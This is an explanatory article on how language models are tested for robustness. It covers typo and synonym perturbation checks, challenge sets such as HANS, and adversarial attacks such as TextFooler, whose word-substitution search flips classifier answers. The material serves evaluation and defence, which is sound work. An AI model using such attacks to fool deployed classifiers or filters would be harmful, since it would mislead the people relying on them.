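# The order of robustness tests for language models: perturbation checks, challenge sets and adversarial attacks

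## The three kinds of robustness test

A language model's robustness is how well it keeps giving correct answers when its inputs differ from those in the ordinary test set. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to process or produce language. The models discussed here sort texts into categories, answer questions or follow written instructions. People make typos, phrase the same request in different ways and sometimes try to trick the system. A model with an excellent test score may handle all of these inputs badly.

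Evaluators look for such failures with three kinds of test. A perturbation check applies a fixed edit automatically, without using the model's answers. The edit, such as a typo or a synonym, doesn't change the correct answer. A challenge set is a collection of items that people build by hand or from templates to test one suspected weakness. In an adversarial attack, a program tries edits and uses the model's responses to search for one that makes the model fail. A common recommendation is to start with perturbation checks, then use challenge sets and finish with attacks.

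### Two tasks, and two ways of using a model

Much of the research uses two simple tasks. Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text is positive or negative (some versions add "neutral"). Its best-known dataset, SST-2, consists of sentences from film reviews. Natural language inference means reading two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and deciding whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The usual datasets are SNLI, with 570,000 pairs based on image captions, and MNLI, which covers several genres of speech and writing. Both tasks are old for the field but still in use. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) trains models on MNLI and SST-2 and then tests them on data from other sources, such as Yelp business reviews.

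People can either fine-tune or prompt a language model to do such a task. To fine-tune a model, developers take one that has already learned from general text and train it further on thousands of labelled examples of the task. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its close relative RoBERTa are the standard cases. A prompted model gets no further training. The user describes the task to a large general-purpose model such as GPT-5, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model answers.

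Neither prompting nor fine-tuning is better on every task. On Nepali sentiment, *NEPSEE* (2026) reports scores of 0.882 to 0.896 for three commercial models with no training data, against 0.877 for the best fine-tuned model. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) also finds that prompted models match or beat fine-tuned ones on sentiment, though they are mostly behind on genre and topic. For inference, *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) reports roughly 90 to 93% on SNLI for fine-tuned models and lower scores for prompted ones. Fine-tuned models also remain in use because they are cheaper to run. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) estimates that those in the BERT family cost a tenth to a hundredth as much as prompting.

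The difference matters for robustness because fine-tuned and prompted models pick up their weaknesses in different places. A fine-tuned model has learned from data that closely resemble its test set, including the quirks. A prompted model has had less chance to learn one dataset's quirks (unless the dataset was in its general training text), but its answers depend on how the user words the request, and *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) warns that comparing models on a single prompt can mislead. Most of the classic robustness results come from fine-tuned models of the BERT generation and may not hold for prompted models.

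### Clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test items that a model answers correctly. Each item has a label, which is the correct answer. Researchers usually collect a large batch of labelled items, shuffle it, train the model on most of it and test on the rest. Testing on held-out items helps detect a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on patterns running through the whole batch, because shuffling puts those patterns in both the training and test sets.

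SNLI has many such habits. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, point to the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat", which almost never occur in its entailment examples but often occur in its contradictions. Presumably the writers found it easy to contradict a caption by mentioning a sleeping person or a cat. A model can therefore get answers right by reacting to "cat" without comparing the two sentences, and this also works on the test set because the same people wrote it. A cue like this, which predicts the answer in the training data but not in general, is called a shortcut.

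In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models had learned to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. This shortcut is right almost nine times in ten on the MNLI training examples where it applies, with 2,158 supporting it and 261 contradicting it. The researchers built a challenge set called HANS, in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of the pairs. For instance, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". Four models that had done well on the MNLI test set mostly scored under 10% on the pairs where the shortcut fails, although guessing would give 50%. BERT got none of the pairs with subject and object swapped right.

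The gap can appear even when the training set is small. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), the best of the models trained on 32 SNLI examples reached 82.9% on SNLI, 71.9% on MNLI and 57.1% on HANS. The SNLI figure alone would badly overstate how well that model handles new sentence pairs.

For prompted models the same-source argument is weaker, but accuracy on clean items can still overstate their ability. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, by about 2%. Raw accuracy also combines what a model can work out with its tendency to favour one answer when it has little to go on. When *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted the nouns from MNLI items, GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer to 65% of them, up from 38%. Its accuracy fell by 28.2 points, but by only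 20.9 after correction for this tendency.

### One review and one sentence pair, three ways

One example is a line from a film review, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality", which is labelled "negative". Another is a premise from SNLI, "A child with wet hair is holding a butterfly decorated beach ball", with the hypothesis "The child is at the beach." The correct answer is "neutral", since people also hold beach balls in gardens.

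A perturbation check might swap two neighbouring letters. The review now ends "totally estranged from raelity", and the hypothesis reads "The child is at the baech." Neither typo would change a reader's answer. The script picks the letters at random and gives every model the same edited items, so the check is easy to run on thousands of texts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this edit to tweets sent to airlines. A BERT model with 92.7% clean accuracy on SST-2 changed its answer on 5.2% of the tweets.

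A challenge set starts with a suspicion about how a model goes wrong. For example, someone might suspect that the sentiment model reacts to gloomy words and ignores how the rest of the sentence changes their meaning. A good test item would be "The characters, cast in cleverly contrived situations, are never estranged from reality", which keeps the gloomy words although the review is now favourable. Because this item is a slight edit of an existing one and the edit changes the correct answer, it belongs in a contrast set, the kind of challenge set that Gardner and colleagues proposed. For the sentence pair, the suspicion could be that the model relies on the word-overlap rule. The hypothesis "A child is holding a butterfly" would test this because it uses only words from the premise, in the same order, but doesn't follow from it.

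Items like these can be much harder for a model than typos. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", where the correct answer is positive or at least neutral, the BERT model that had passed nearly all the typo tests failed 84.8% of the time. RoBERTa, which scored only two points higher on the clean test, failed 7.2% of the time. The clean and typo scores gave little indication of that difference.

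*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack used on the two examples. Its program, TextFooler, finds the words that most influence a model's answer and tries synonyms for them until the answer changes. TextFooler rewrote the review as "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." The model under attack got the original right and the altered version wrong, and MIT News used this example to explain the method to lay readers. TextFooler rewrote the hypothesis as "The youngster is at the shore", which changed the answer of a fine-tuned BERT. "Engineered circumstances" may be less scornful than "contrived situations". A typo script would not have found these substitutions, and TextFooler might well have chosen different ones against another model.

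### Average case and worst case

Behind the contrast between the blind edit and the searched-for edit are two different quantities. Suppose there are $n$ test items, and for each item $i$ a set $S_i$ of allowed edits, say all replacements of words by listed synonyms. Write $c_i(e)=1$ if the model answers item $i$ correctly after edit $e$, and $0$ if it doesn't. An evaluator who draws $k$ edits $e_{i1},\dots,e_{ik}$ from $S_i$ without regard to the model can compute the average-case accuracy, the mean over items and sampled edits:

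$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_i(e_{ij})$$

Worst-case accuracy gives an item credit only if the model survives every allowed edit. It is the mean over items of the minimum over all of $S_i$:

$$W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{e\in S_i}c_i(e)$$

The second can never exceed the first, and the proof takes two lines:

$$\min_{e\in S_i}c_i(e)\le c_i(e_{ij})\ \text{for every } j,\quad\text{so}\quad \min_{e\in S_i}c_i(e)\le\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_i(e_{ij})$$

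$$\text{and taking the mean of both sides over all items gives}\quad W\le A.$$

Average-case and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. If each of a hundred reviews has twenty allowed edits and exactly one of the twenty causes the model to make an error, average-case accuracy over all the edits is 95% and worst-case accuracy is zero.

Real figures show the same pattern in milder form. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, gave prompted models eleven wordings of each request and scored the replies by how often a judge would prefer them to GPT-4's. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.2% over all wordings and 9.4% on the worst wording of each request. These are win rates rather than accuracies, but the average and the minimum work the same way. Researchers already knew the pattern from image recognition. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard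 (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, recount that classifiers that hold up fairly well under random noise fail on small changes chosen to fool them. Some benchmarks now report both the average and the worst case. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, report one failure rate that counts an item as broken if any of its edited versions fools the model, and another that counts every edited version separately.

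The inequality holds only when the sampled edits come from the same set $S_i$ over which the minimum is taken. A typo check and a synonym attack draw on different sets, so a model can do worse on the typos.

Researchers can rarely compute $W$ for text. TextFooler starts from up to 50 synonyms per word, so a twenty-word review can have more than $10^{34}$ possible versions before any filtering. In Jin and colleagues' tests on BERT, it sent an average of 166 queries, or single requests to the model, per review. An attack that finds nothing may have missed a version that the model would misclassify, so accuracy after an attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

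Even so, that modest search cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. The attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct items that the attack breaks, was about 87%. When the researchers picked at random which words to replace, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. That figure probably understates average-case accuracy, because the program still queried the model to choose the replacements.

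### Two opposite faults

A model can fail an edited item in two ways, which *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) calls over-sensitivity and over-stability. An over-sensitive model changes its answer when the correct answer stays the same, as the attacked model did with the review. An over-stable model keeps its answer when the correct answer changes, like a model that takes "The lawyer visited the doctors" to mean the same as "The doctors visited the lawyer".

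Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) define both in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer to input $x$ and $O(x)$ the true answer, and suppose the two agree. An edited input $\tilde{x}$ shows over-sensitivity if $f(\tilde{x})\neq f(x)$ while $O(\tilde{x})=O(x)$, and over-stability if $f(\tilde{x})=f(x)$ while $O(\tilde{x})\neq O(x)$. One of their MNLI pairs shows over-stability. The premise is that employers are still driving, and BERT correctly classified it as entailing a hypothesis about employers continuing to operate motor vehicles. After the attack replaced "employers" with "employee" in the hypothesis, BERT still answered "entailment" with 99.5% confidence.

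Perturbation checks expose over-sensitivity but not over-stability, because their edits are designed never to change the correct answer. A model that answers "negative" to everything would never change its answer under a typo. A contrast set would expose this model, because it groups near-identical texts that have different correct answers. Gardner and colleagues give credit only when a model gets every text in a group right. Other challenge sets can test for either fault. HANS targets over-stability, while the suite of Ribeiro and colleagues also includes edits that should not change the answer, such as swapping one person's name for another.

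Attacks usually search among synonyms and so expose over-sensitivity, but a search among antonyms, like the one that produced "employee", exposes over-stability. Jia and Liang's own attack adds a sentence that looks relevant to the question but doesn't answer it. The model's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same, which looks like over-sensitivity. They still classed the fault as over-stability, on the grounds that the model can't distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it.

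Reducing one fault can worsen the other. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with random synonym replacements, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36.6% to 10.6%, but the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 57.5% to 63.3%. With RoBERTa, the antonym rate rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. Synonym tests alone would have shown a clear improvement. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, therefore treat edits that keep the answer and edits that change it as complementary, and want researchers to use both.

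Evaluators now run these tests in a different order from the one in which they were invented. Hand-built suites of test sentences came first, well before anyone used a program to search for inputs that would make a neural network fail.

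## The case for testing from easy to hard

The advice to start with simple edits goes back to *Robustness Gym*, a preprint of January 2021 in which Goel, Rajani and colleagues presented a software toolkit for testing language models and guidance on which test to run next. They argued that existing tools helped people build one kind of test but gave little help in choosing between kinds. Few developers published any test results. In September 2020, only 197 of the 3,301 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, came with any information about their evaluation.

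Goel and colleagues give their advice on order in two sentences of the preprint. Initial evaluations "might" use simple tests such as synonym substitution, and models that withstand them "might then" face harder challenge sets or adversarial attacks. They don't rank challenge sets against attacks, so the usual three-stage order goes slightly further than their advice. They also don't argue directly for testing from easy to hard. The case for it comes partly from their remarks on resources and partly from other work, much of it on images.

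### Four kinds of test

The toolkit supports transformations, evaluation sets, attacks and subpopulations. Transformations are mostly perturbation checks, though some change the correct answer. Evaluation sets include challenge sets and any other outside data, such as new film reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist. Its example of an attack adds the string "aaaabbbb" to the end of reviews, which makes a model misclassify them.

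A subpopulation is a slice of the existing test set on which the model may do badly, such as film reviews of under 50 words. Testing one requires no new or edited text, because the evaluator only sorts answers the model has already given. But results on small slices can mislead. In the June 2021 version of their paper, Goel and colleagues report on a BERT model that had 90.9% accuracy on SNLI overall but 79.5% on premises containing a negation. There were only 39 such items, so the margin of error is about 13 points either way and the drop could be due to chance.

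### Choosing the next test

Four things should guide the choice, according to Goel and colleagues: the task, the goal, the available resources and the results so far.

For a well-studied task, earlier research shows where models tend to fail, and public challenge sets such as HANS are ready to use. The task also limits which tests apply. A test based on word overlap, for instance, needs an input with two texts to compare.

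People may test a model to see whether it handles unfamiliar data, to detect bias against particular groups, or to keep out malicious users. Security is a large exception to starting with easy tests. Spammers will look for wording that gets past a filter, so the preprint advises anyone concerned with security to concentrate on attacks.

Resources include computing power, data, labour and expertise. An evaluator without graphics processors can still examine subpopulations but should avoid adversarial attacks. A hospital that can't easily obtain more clinical notes can transform the ones it has. Standard paraphrases save the work of writing new items. A custom challenge set may need someone who knows the subject.

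Testing from easy to hard is one of four suggested ways to use earlier results. A second is to go from coarse to fine. The evaluator of a question-answering system might first compare long questions with short ones, and later look at questions about the Beatles if users will ask many of those. A third, "explore to exploit", is to search many slices of the data for weaknesses and then study the weak areas more closely. The fourth is to go from generic to targeted, running the field's standard tests before building new ones for the model's intended use.

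Ordering tests from easy to hard can conflict with ordering them from generic to targeted. Synonym substitution is easy and generic, so it comes early in both. HANS is hard for many models but also generic, since anyone working on inference can download it. It would therefore come at the start of a generic-to-targeted sequence but later in an easy-to-hard one. Goel and colleagues don't settle such conflicts. They stress that there is no "silver bullet" and describe their guidance as a way to start research on the question.

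### Keeping the old tests

A model that has passed a test may fail it after retraining. Software engineers deal with the same problem through regression testing, rerunning old tests after every change to check that nothing has broken. Goel and colleagues recommend this for language models, and their toolkit lets users save numbered versions of a test collection.

Fixing one weakness can create another. As described earlier, training BERT on synonym replacements made it more resistant to synonym attacks but more vulnerable to antonym attacks. A developer who kept only the synonym test would have missed the second effect.

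Perturbation checks and challenge sets work well as regression tests because every version of the model gets the same items. When an adversarial attack is rerun on each version, it produces different edits, so a change in the score could come from the model or from chance in the search. Developers can reuse the successful edits, but those edits exploit the old version's weaknesses and may be too easy for the new one.

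### Computing and labour

A perturbation check needs one query for each edited item, while an attack needs many. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a toolkit with 80 kinds of transformation and 16 attacks, separates the two for this reason. Its transformations edit texts without querying the model, so the same edited texts can be used to test every model, and the toolkit offers 6,903 ready-made datasets. Its attacks need the model's prediction scores and must be rerun for each model.

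The possible saving is easy to estimate. Let $c_1$ be the cost of the cheap test and $c_2$ the cost of the attack, and suppose the evaluator rejects a model as soon as it fails either one. If a share $p$ of models fail the cheap test and a share $q$ fail the attack, the expected cost per model is

$$c_1+(1-p)\,c_2\quad\text{with the cheap test first,}\qquad c_2+(1-q)\,c_1\quad\text{with the attack first.}$$

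Running the perturbation check before the attack takes fewer queries whenever $p/c_1>q/c_2$, that is, when the check rejects more models per query. Suppose the check makes five edits to each of 1,000 reviews, for 5,000 queries, and the attack uses 166 queries per review, as TextFooler did on BERT, for 166,000. Even if the attack rejects every model, the check should come first as long as it rejects more than about 3% of them.

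This calculation assumes that the attack takes the same amount of computation on every model. In practice, an attack that moves on from an item once it has found an error takes little computation on a fragile model. In image recognition, the standard package AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that it used 183 queries per image on a model that failed on every image, and 7,566 on one that still classified 77.1% of them correctly. The models that a quick test would reject may therefore be the ones that take the least computation to attack.

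The stages differ less clearly in the labour they require than in the computing. Writing a new challenge set takes skilled people a long time, which is a reason to postpone it. But if a suitable set already exists, running it takes one query per item, the same as a typo check, so neither labour nor computing is a reason to run the typo check first.

Testing from easy to hard saves money only if the evaluator stops after a failure, or repairs the model before running the expensive tests. If the evaluator runs every test anyway, the order doesn't change the cost.

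### Finding the cause of a failure

Simple tests also make failures easier to explain, because the evaluator knows exactly what changed. When Goel and colleagues introduced keyboard typos into SNLI, their BERT model's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 65.8%. The model answered "contradiction" for 44% of the items, although only a third were contradictions. A developer can see from this that misspellings cause the errors and push the model towards "contradiction".

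The results of an attack are harder to interpret because the program changes different words in different items and usually stops at the first edit that works. If a model has trouble with rare words, a synonym attack can succeed repeatedly by inserting them, and the evaluator may learn little about the model's other faults. If the developer repaired that fault first, the attack would have to exploit a different one. This argument is sensible, but it assumes that the developer will repair the model between stages.

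A test may also clearly diagnose a fault that is only minor. According to Gui and colleagues, it is difficult to find the core defects of a particular task with general edits. The BERT sentiment model described earlier passed nearly all its typo tests but failed badly on one kind of negation. Knowing precisely how it handled typos would not have helped anyone find that weakness.

### Failures count for more than passes

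The most rigorous argument for starting with cheap tests is that a bad result settles something and a good result doesn't. Let $S_i$ again be the set of edits that a model should withstand on item $i$, and let $T_i$ be the smaller set that a cheap test tries. With $c_i(e)$ as before, and because every edit in $T_i$ is also in $S_i$,

$$\min_{e\in S_i}c_i(e)\;\le\;\min_{e\in T_i}c_i(e)\;\le\;\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{e\in T_i}c_i(e).$$

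Averaged over all items, worst-case accuracy can't be higher than accuracy on the easy test. Further tests can lower this upper limit but not raise it.

Suppose a company requires a worst-case accuracy of at least 80% on a set of edits that includes keyboard typos. The BERT model's 65.8% accuracy on typos is enough to reject it without running an attack, because its worst-case accuracy can't be higher than that. If the model had scored 95% on typos, its worst-case accuracy could still have been anything from zero to 95%, so the company would have learned almost nothing about whether to accept it.

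The argument applies only if the model must withstand the easy edits in use. Failing a typo check is no reason to reject a model that will only receive spell-checked text. The edits must also leave the correct answer unchanged, or the test will count correct answers as errors. The limit is exact only for the items tested, so a claim about future inputs needs a margin of error.

This asymmetry applies to every practical series of tests. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's robustness by its highest risk over a whole family of allowed attacks, and nobody can run every attack in a large family. *Dynabench* (2021) concludes that good scores on challenge sets can't by themselves show that a model has learned what its developers intended, because results on such sets can be unstable and many sets lack statistical power.

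Testing from easy to hard can also shorten the later stages. If typos have already made the model fail on 342 of 1,000 items, an evaluator needs to run an attack only on the other 658 to improve the estimate of worst-case accuracy. To measure the attack's own success rate as well, the evaluator still has to run it on every item the model originally got right.

The BERT report also shows that "easy" and "hard" can be poor labels. The same model's accuracy was 80.3% under BAE, an attack that replaces words with ones suggested by a language model, but 65.8% on random typos. The comparison is rough because the attack covered 2,920 items and the typo test 9,140. Still, a company that required 80% accuracy and ran only the attack would have accepted the model.

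### Early rejection of an image classifier

Scionis and colleagues study early rejection in image recognition, where researchers can measure the size of an edit exactly. They combine attacks into packages of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They count each pass through the network as a query, whether it computes an answer or works backwards to calculate how each pixel affects that answer. Every larger package contains the smaller ones, so it never uncovers fewer errors than they do.

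In their example, a developer has tested an established model with the full package and wants to know whether a new model is more robust. The developer runs the smallest package on the new model with the same images and plots the share of images it still gets right as the permitted change grows. If the new model's curve is below the established model's everywhere, the developer can stop after using a third of the budget. If the curves are close together or cross, the developer continues the same run with more queries.

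Each colour value could change by at most 8 steps out of 255. Under this limit, the new model still got 36.0% of the images right after 4,000 queries, while the established model got 66.7% right after 12,000. Stopping early was the right decision by this measure, because the remaining 8,000 queries did not change the new model's score.

The established model's 66.7% is also only an upper limit, and a stronger attack might reduce it. The developer can therefore be sure only that the new model would score lower than the established one under the same 12,000-query package. A fixed requirement, like the company's 80%, avoids this difficulty because only the new model's score is uncertain.

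Rejection can also be a mistake if the developer has tested the wrong kind of change. The ranking of the two models reverses when the limit is on how many pixels an attacker may alter, so a developer worried about small patches of altered pixels would have rejected the better model. On a score out of 100 that summarises robustness across all sizes of change, the rejected model gets 64.6 and the established one 36.0. With a limit on the total change to the image, the scores are 60.0 and 25.5.

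All the attacks in the packages use gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't properly assess models that hide their gradients. None of their numbers apply to text, though the reasoning about upper limits does.

### Simple attackers first

An earlier argument for starting with simple tests also comes from image recognition. By 2018, researchers had proposed many defences against adversarial attacks, and others had shown at least 18 of them to be weaker than reported. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this a "cycle of falsification" in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Computing the true worst case is intractable in general, so researchers had judged defences by the attacks they tried. When an attack failed, they couldn't tell whether the defence was strong or the attack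 was weak.

Error under random changes is much easier to measure because it is an ordinary average, and another team can repeat the measurement and get nearly the same number. Gilmer and colleagues therefore want researchers to begin with simple attackers who apply random transformations that leave the content recognisable. A model must resist these attackers before it can resist sophisticated ones, because an attacker who knows the model fully can always copy one who knows nothing about it, provided both may make the same changes.

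This also helps evaluators catch badly run attacks. If a model appears more robust against the stronger attacker than against the weaker one, the stronger attack has probably missed errors that exist. Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion". The BERT scores of 65.8% on typos and 80.3% under the BAE attack look similar but aren't an example of it, because BAE substitutes words and can't make typos.

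To show how much a simple attacker can do, Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for a dataset of handwritten digits. Its designers had made it resistant to small changes in every pixel, and nobody had yet broken it with such changes. The researchers instead drew a straight line at a random angle across the images. This method found an error in a median of six queries and needed no knowledge of the model or its training data.

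They also thought attackers using simple methods were the more realistic threat. People with no expertise in machine learning were using photographs of ordinary objects to fool a phone app that recognises hot dogs. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which is easier than designing a subtle sticker for it.

Gilmer and colleagues make clear that passing such tests doesn't show that a model is safe. Developers can sometimes train a model to handle one family of random changes without making it more robust in general, so they suggest keeping some families out of training and testing on those. Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagrees with his coauthors about how to count errors. Some simple attacks reliably find errors in a region so thin that random sampling would essentially never land in it. In his view, how easily an attacker can find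 and repeat an error matters more than how common it is.

### The Salesforce case study

Goel and colleagues tried out their approach with a member of the team behind Einstein, Salesforce's commercial sentiment system. The study took place over a three-hour video call, with one of the researchers running the toolkit on a laptop without a graphics processor. The researchers could submit texts and receive predictions, but had no direct access to the model.

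The team was mainly interested in bias, so it started with subpopulations of texts that mention identity groups. It found no drop in performance for any of nine identity words. It then sorted the texts by topic, and the worst results were up to 18% below average. Four transformations that imitated typing errors or paraphrased the text lowered performance by 6%. Finally, performance was 5% lower on a public sentiment dataset from outside the company.

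The researchers examined 172 subpopulations, and performance fell significantly on 12. Some of these drops may be flukes. If the threshold was the conventional 5%, about nine of the 172 would cross it by chance even if the model were equally good on all of them. The 12 are a useful list of topics to check again with more data.

The study does show that a small team can use easy tests to find possible weaknesses in a commercial system in an afternoon. The largest drop came from the easiest kind of test, and the Salesforce employee described the subpopulations as "very insightful". But the researchers ran no attacks and didn't try the tests in any other order. The team's questions determined which test came next, and the model's performance on the transformations did not decide whether the team tested it on the outside dataset. The study therefore can't show that going from easy to hard finds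 more weaknesses, or finds them sooner, than starting elsewhere.

### What became of the advice

The published version of the paper, by Goel and colleagues in June 2021, does not include the orderings. It describes the toolkit but leaves out the guidance on choosing tests and the Salesforce study. It is a short paper about software, so they may have been left out for lack of space.

Some later evaluations left out the last stage, adversarial attacks. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models across many tasks, did so because the attacks would have needed too many queries. It measured robustness with transformations and with contrast sets that change the correct answer. It used contrast sets wherever they existed, regardless of how a model scored on the transformations.

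To test the advice properly, researchers would give several teams the same models and budget, have them run the stages in different orders, and count the real weaknesses each team found. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

The toolkit from Gui and colleagues avoids the question of order for most tests because, by default, it applies every single transformation to the dataset and reports all the results together. They ran over 67,000 evaluations on 95 models and found that BERT's accuracy fell by more than 50% on some tasks, including natural language inference. Of the 80 transformations, 20 are general ones such as typos and 60 target a particular task. One of the targeted ones changes "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" to "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" to test whether a model notices that the opinion of the burgers has reversed. Once someone has written the program for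 it, this test needs no more queries than a typo test, so saving queries is no reason to run the general tests first.

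## What perturbation checks measure and reveal

Perturbation checks look for over-sensitivity, that is, answers that change when the correct answer doesn't. Evaluators usually report the result as a drop in accuracy, which can hide much of what happened. Let $b$ be the share of items that go from right to wrong after the edit, and $r$ the share that go from wrong to right. Then

$$\text{drop in accuracy}=b-r,\qquad\text{share of items that flip}=b+r.$$

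An edit can change one answer in ten without changing a model's accuracy, if it turns 5% of the answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. In *perturber*, a catalogue of edits from IBM, Tran (2026) reports, for example, that swapping easily confused words such as "their" and "there" barely changed any model's accuracy but changed around fifty of each model's answers.

### Replacing words with synonyms

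Suppose the test item is a favourable review, "The lead gives a fine performance." Synonym substitution then goes as follows:

1. The script picks a word, usually at random. It leaves out words like "not", because changing them could reverse the meaning. Here it picks "fine".
2. It lists candidates from a thesaurus, which might offer "excellent", "thin" and "penalty". It can also use word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program has learned from text. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors.
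3. It removes candidates that are the wrong part of speech. "Penalty" is a noun, so it goes.
4. It removes candidates that don't fit the context. "Thin" is an adjective but has the wrong sense. A program can often detect this by comparing vectors for the whole sentence before and after the change.
5. It puts in "excellent", and the model classifies both versions.

The standard measure of similarity between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them, $u\cdot v/(\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$, which is 1 when they point the same way. A well-known weakness is that a filter based on similarity alone can let antonyms through, because words like "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts and so have similar vectors.

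*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) applies the procedure to medical exam questions. The program finds the medical terms, looks up synonyms in a specialised tool and chooses the one with the highest cosine similarity. It correctly replaces "fever" with "pyrexia", but in another of the paper's examples it replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument. An error on that sentence would be weak evidence of a fault in the model.

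Because of such errors, researchers often have people check the substitutions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) made spelling edits automatically but had three annotators review the edits to whole words.

A failure on a good synonym suggests that the model relies on a particular word more than on its meaning. It can also mean that the model hasn't learned the new word well, since a synonym like "pyrexia" is much rarer than "fever". To help separate the two explanations, evaluators can also try synonyms about as common as the original word.

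### Typos, spaces, formatting and paraphrases

To add typos, a script alters one letter in a share of the words by replacing it with a letter from a neighbouring key, swapping it with the next letter, doubling it or deleting it. Spacing edits split a word in two, join two words or insert extra spaces. Formatting edits change the layout, for example by turning a numbered list into bullet points or wrapping the text in quotation marks. For paraphrases, the evaluator usually asks another language model to reword the question.

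Tran's catalogue contains 68 edits in 11 families. Some are invisible to a reader, such as replacing a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. For most of the edits, the user supplies a number called a seed that fixes the random choices, so anyone who uses the same seed gets exactly the same text. Paraphrases aren't repeatable in this way because the model that writes them can produce a different wording each time.

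The catalogue is useful because researchers mean different things by "typos". One team may damage a tenth of the words and another may damage half. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested typos in 10, 30 and 50% of the words on open models with up to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. On the MMLU exam, accuracy generally fell as the share of typos rose, and Phi-3.5-mini lost as much as 10.6%. On a harder version of the exam, two small Gemma models did slightly better with typos than without. *LANTERN* found no clear link between a model's size and its robustness.

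At the higher shares, the text can become hard to read. One of Kodavali and Singh's examples begins "Which ov thr following fallacies happens which slmeone concludes", where the script also changed "when" to "which". To show that the edits were harmless, they compared word frequencies and sentence vectors across the original and edited datasets. This comparison can't show whether any particular question still has the same answer.

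Tran checked meaning more directly by asking a language model whether 313 pairs of texts meant the same. The model said yes for all the formatting and padding edits but for only 74% of the word-level ones. The pairs came from six original texts, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that word-level edits need more checking than formatting edits.

### Early results in translation

Some of the best-known early results come from machine translation. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) damaged transcripts of talks in French, German and Czech, then had three systems translate them into English. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

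A German system called Nematus scored 34.2 on clean text. Swapping two letters in every word of four or more letters cut the score to 3.4, and replacing one letter in every word with the letter on a neighbouring key cut it to 0.6. A German speaker easily translated a similarly scrambled passage that all three systems failed to translate.

Few people make a typo in every word, so Belinkov and Bisk also collected real mistakes from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays. They misspelled every word for which they had a real mistake, which was about 40% of the words in the German test. Nematus scored 10.7 on that text. Spell-checking helped only a little. On French text with real mistakes, Google Translate's score fell from 43.3 to 16.7, and correcting the text first raised it to 21.4.

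Training on damaged text helped mainly with the same kind of damage. One French system trained on keyboard typos scored 29.8 on keyboard typos but 13.2 on real mistakes. The same system trained on real mistakes scored 27.5 on those and 5.3 on keyboard typos. A developer who tested only the kind of error used in training would have thought either version robust. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) later reported more encouraging results. Training on a mixture of artificial errors recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the quality lost to real errors, though it had no significant effect on a separate test of noisy text.

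By 2022 these checks were part of general evaluations. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* tested 30 prompted models on mildly edited test items and counted each model's worst result on each item. This gives a worst-case accuracy, but only over one fixed list of edits used for every model.

### Tokens and memorised wording

A language model normally reads tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens, which are whole common words or fragments of rarer ones. "Because" may be a single token, while "becquse" becomes several fragments that the model has rarely seen together. This is a likely reason typos do so much damage.

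Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested this explanation by comparing typos with filler such as "um" and "you know". Both add tokens, but only typos break up words. With 10% of words affected, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with keyboard typos and to 56.9% with swapped letters. With filler it was 84.0%, so the extra length did not explain the drops.

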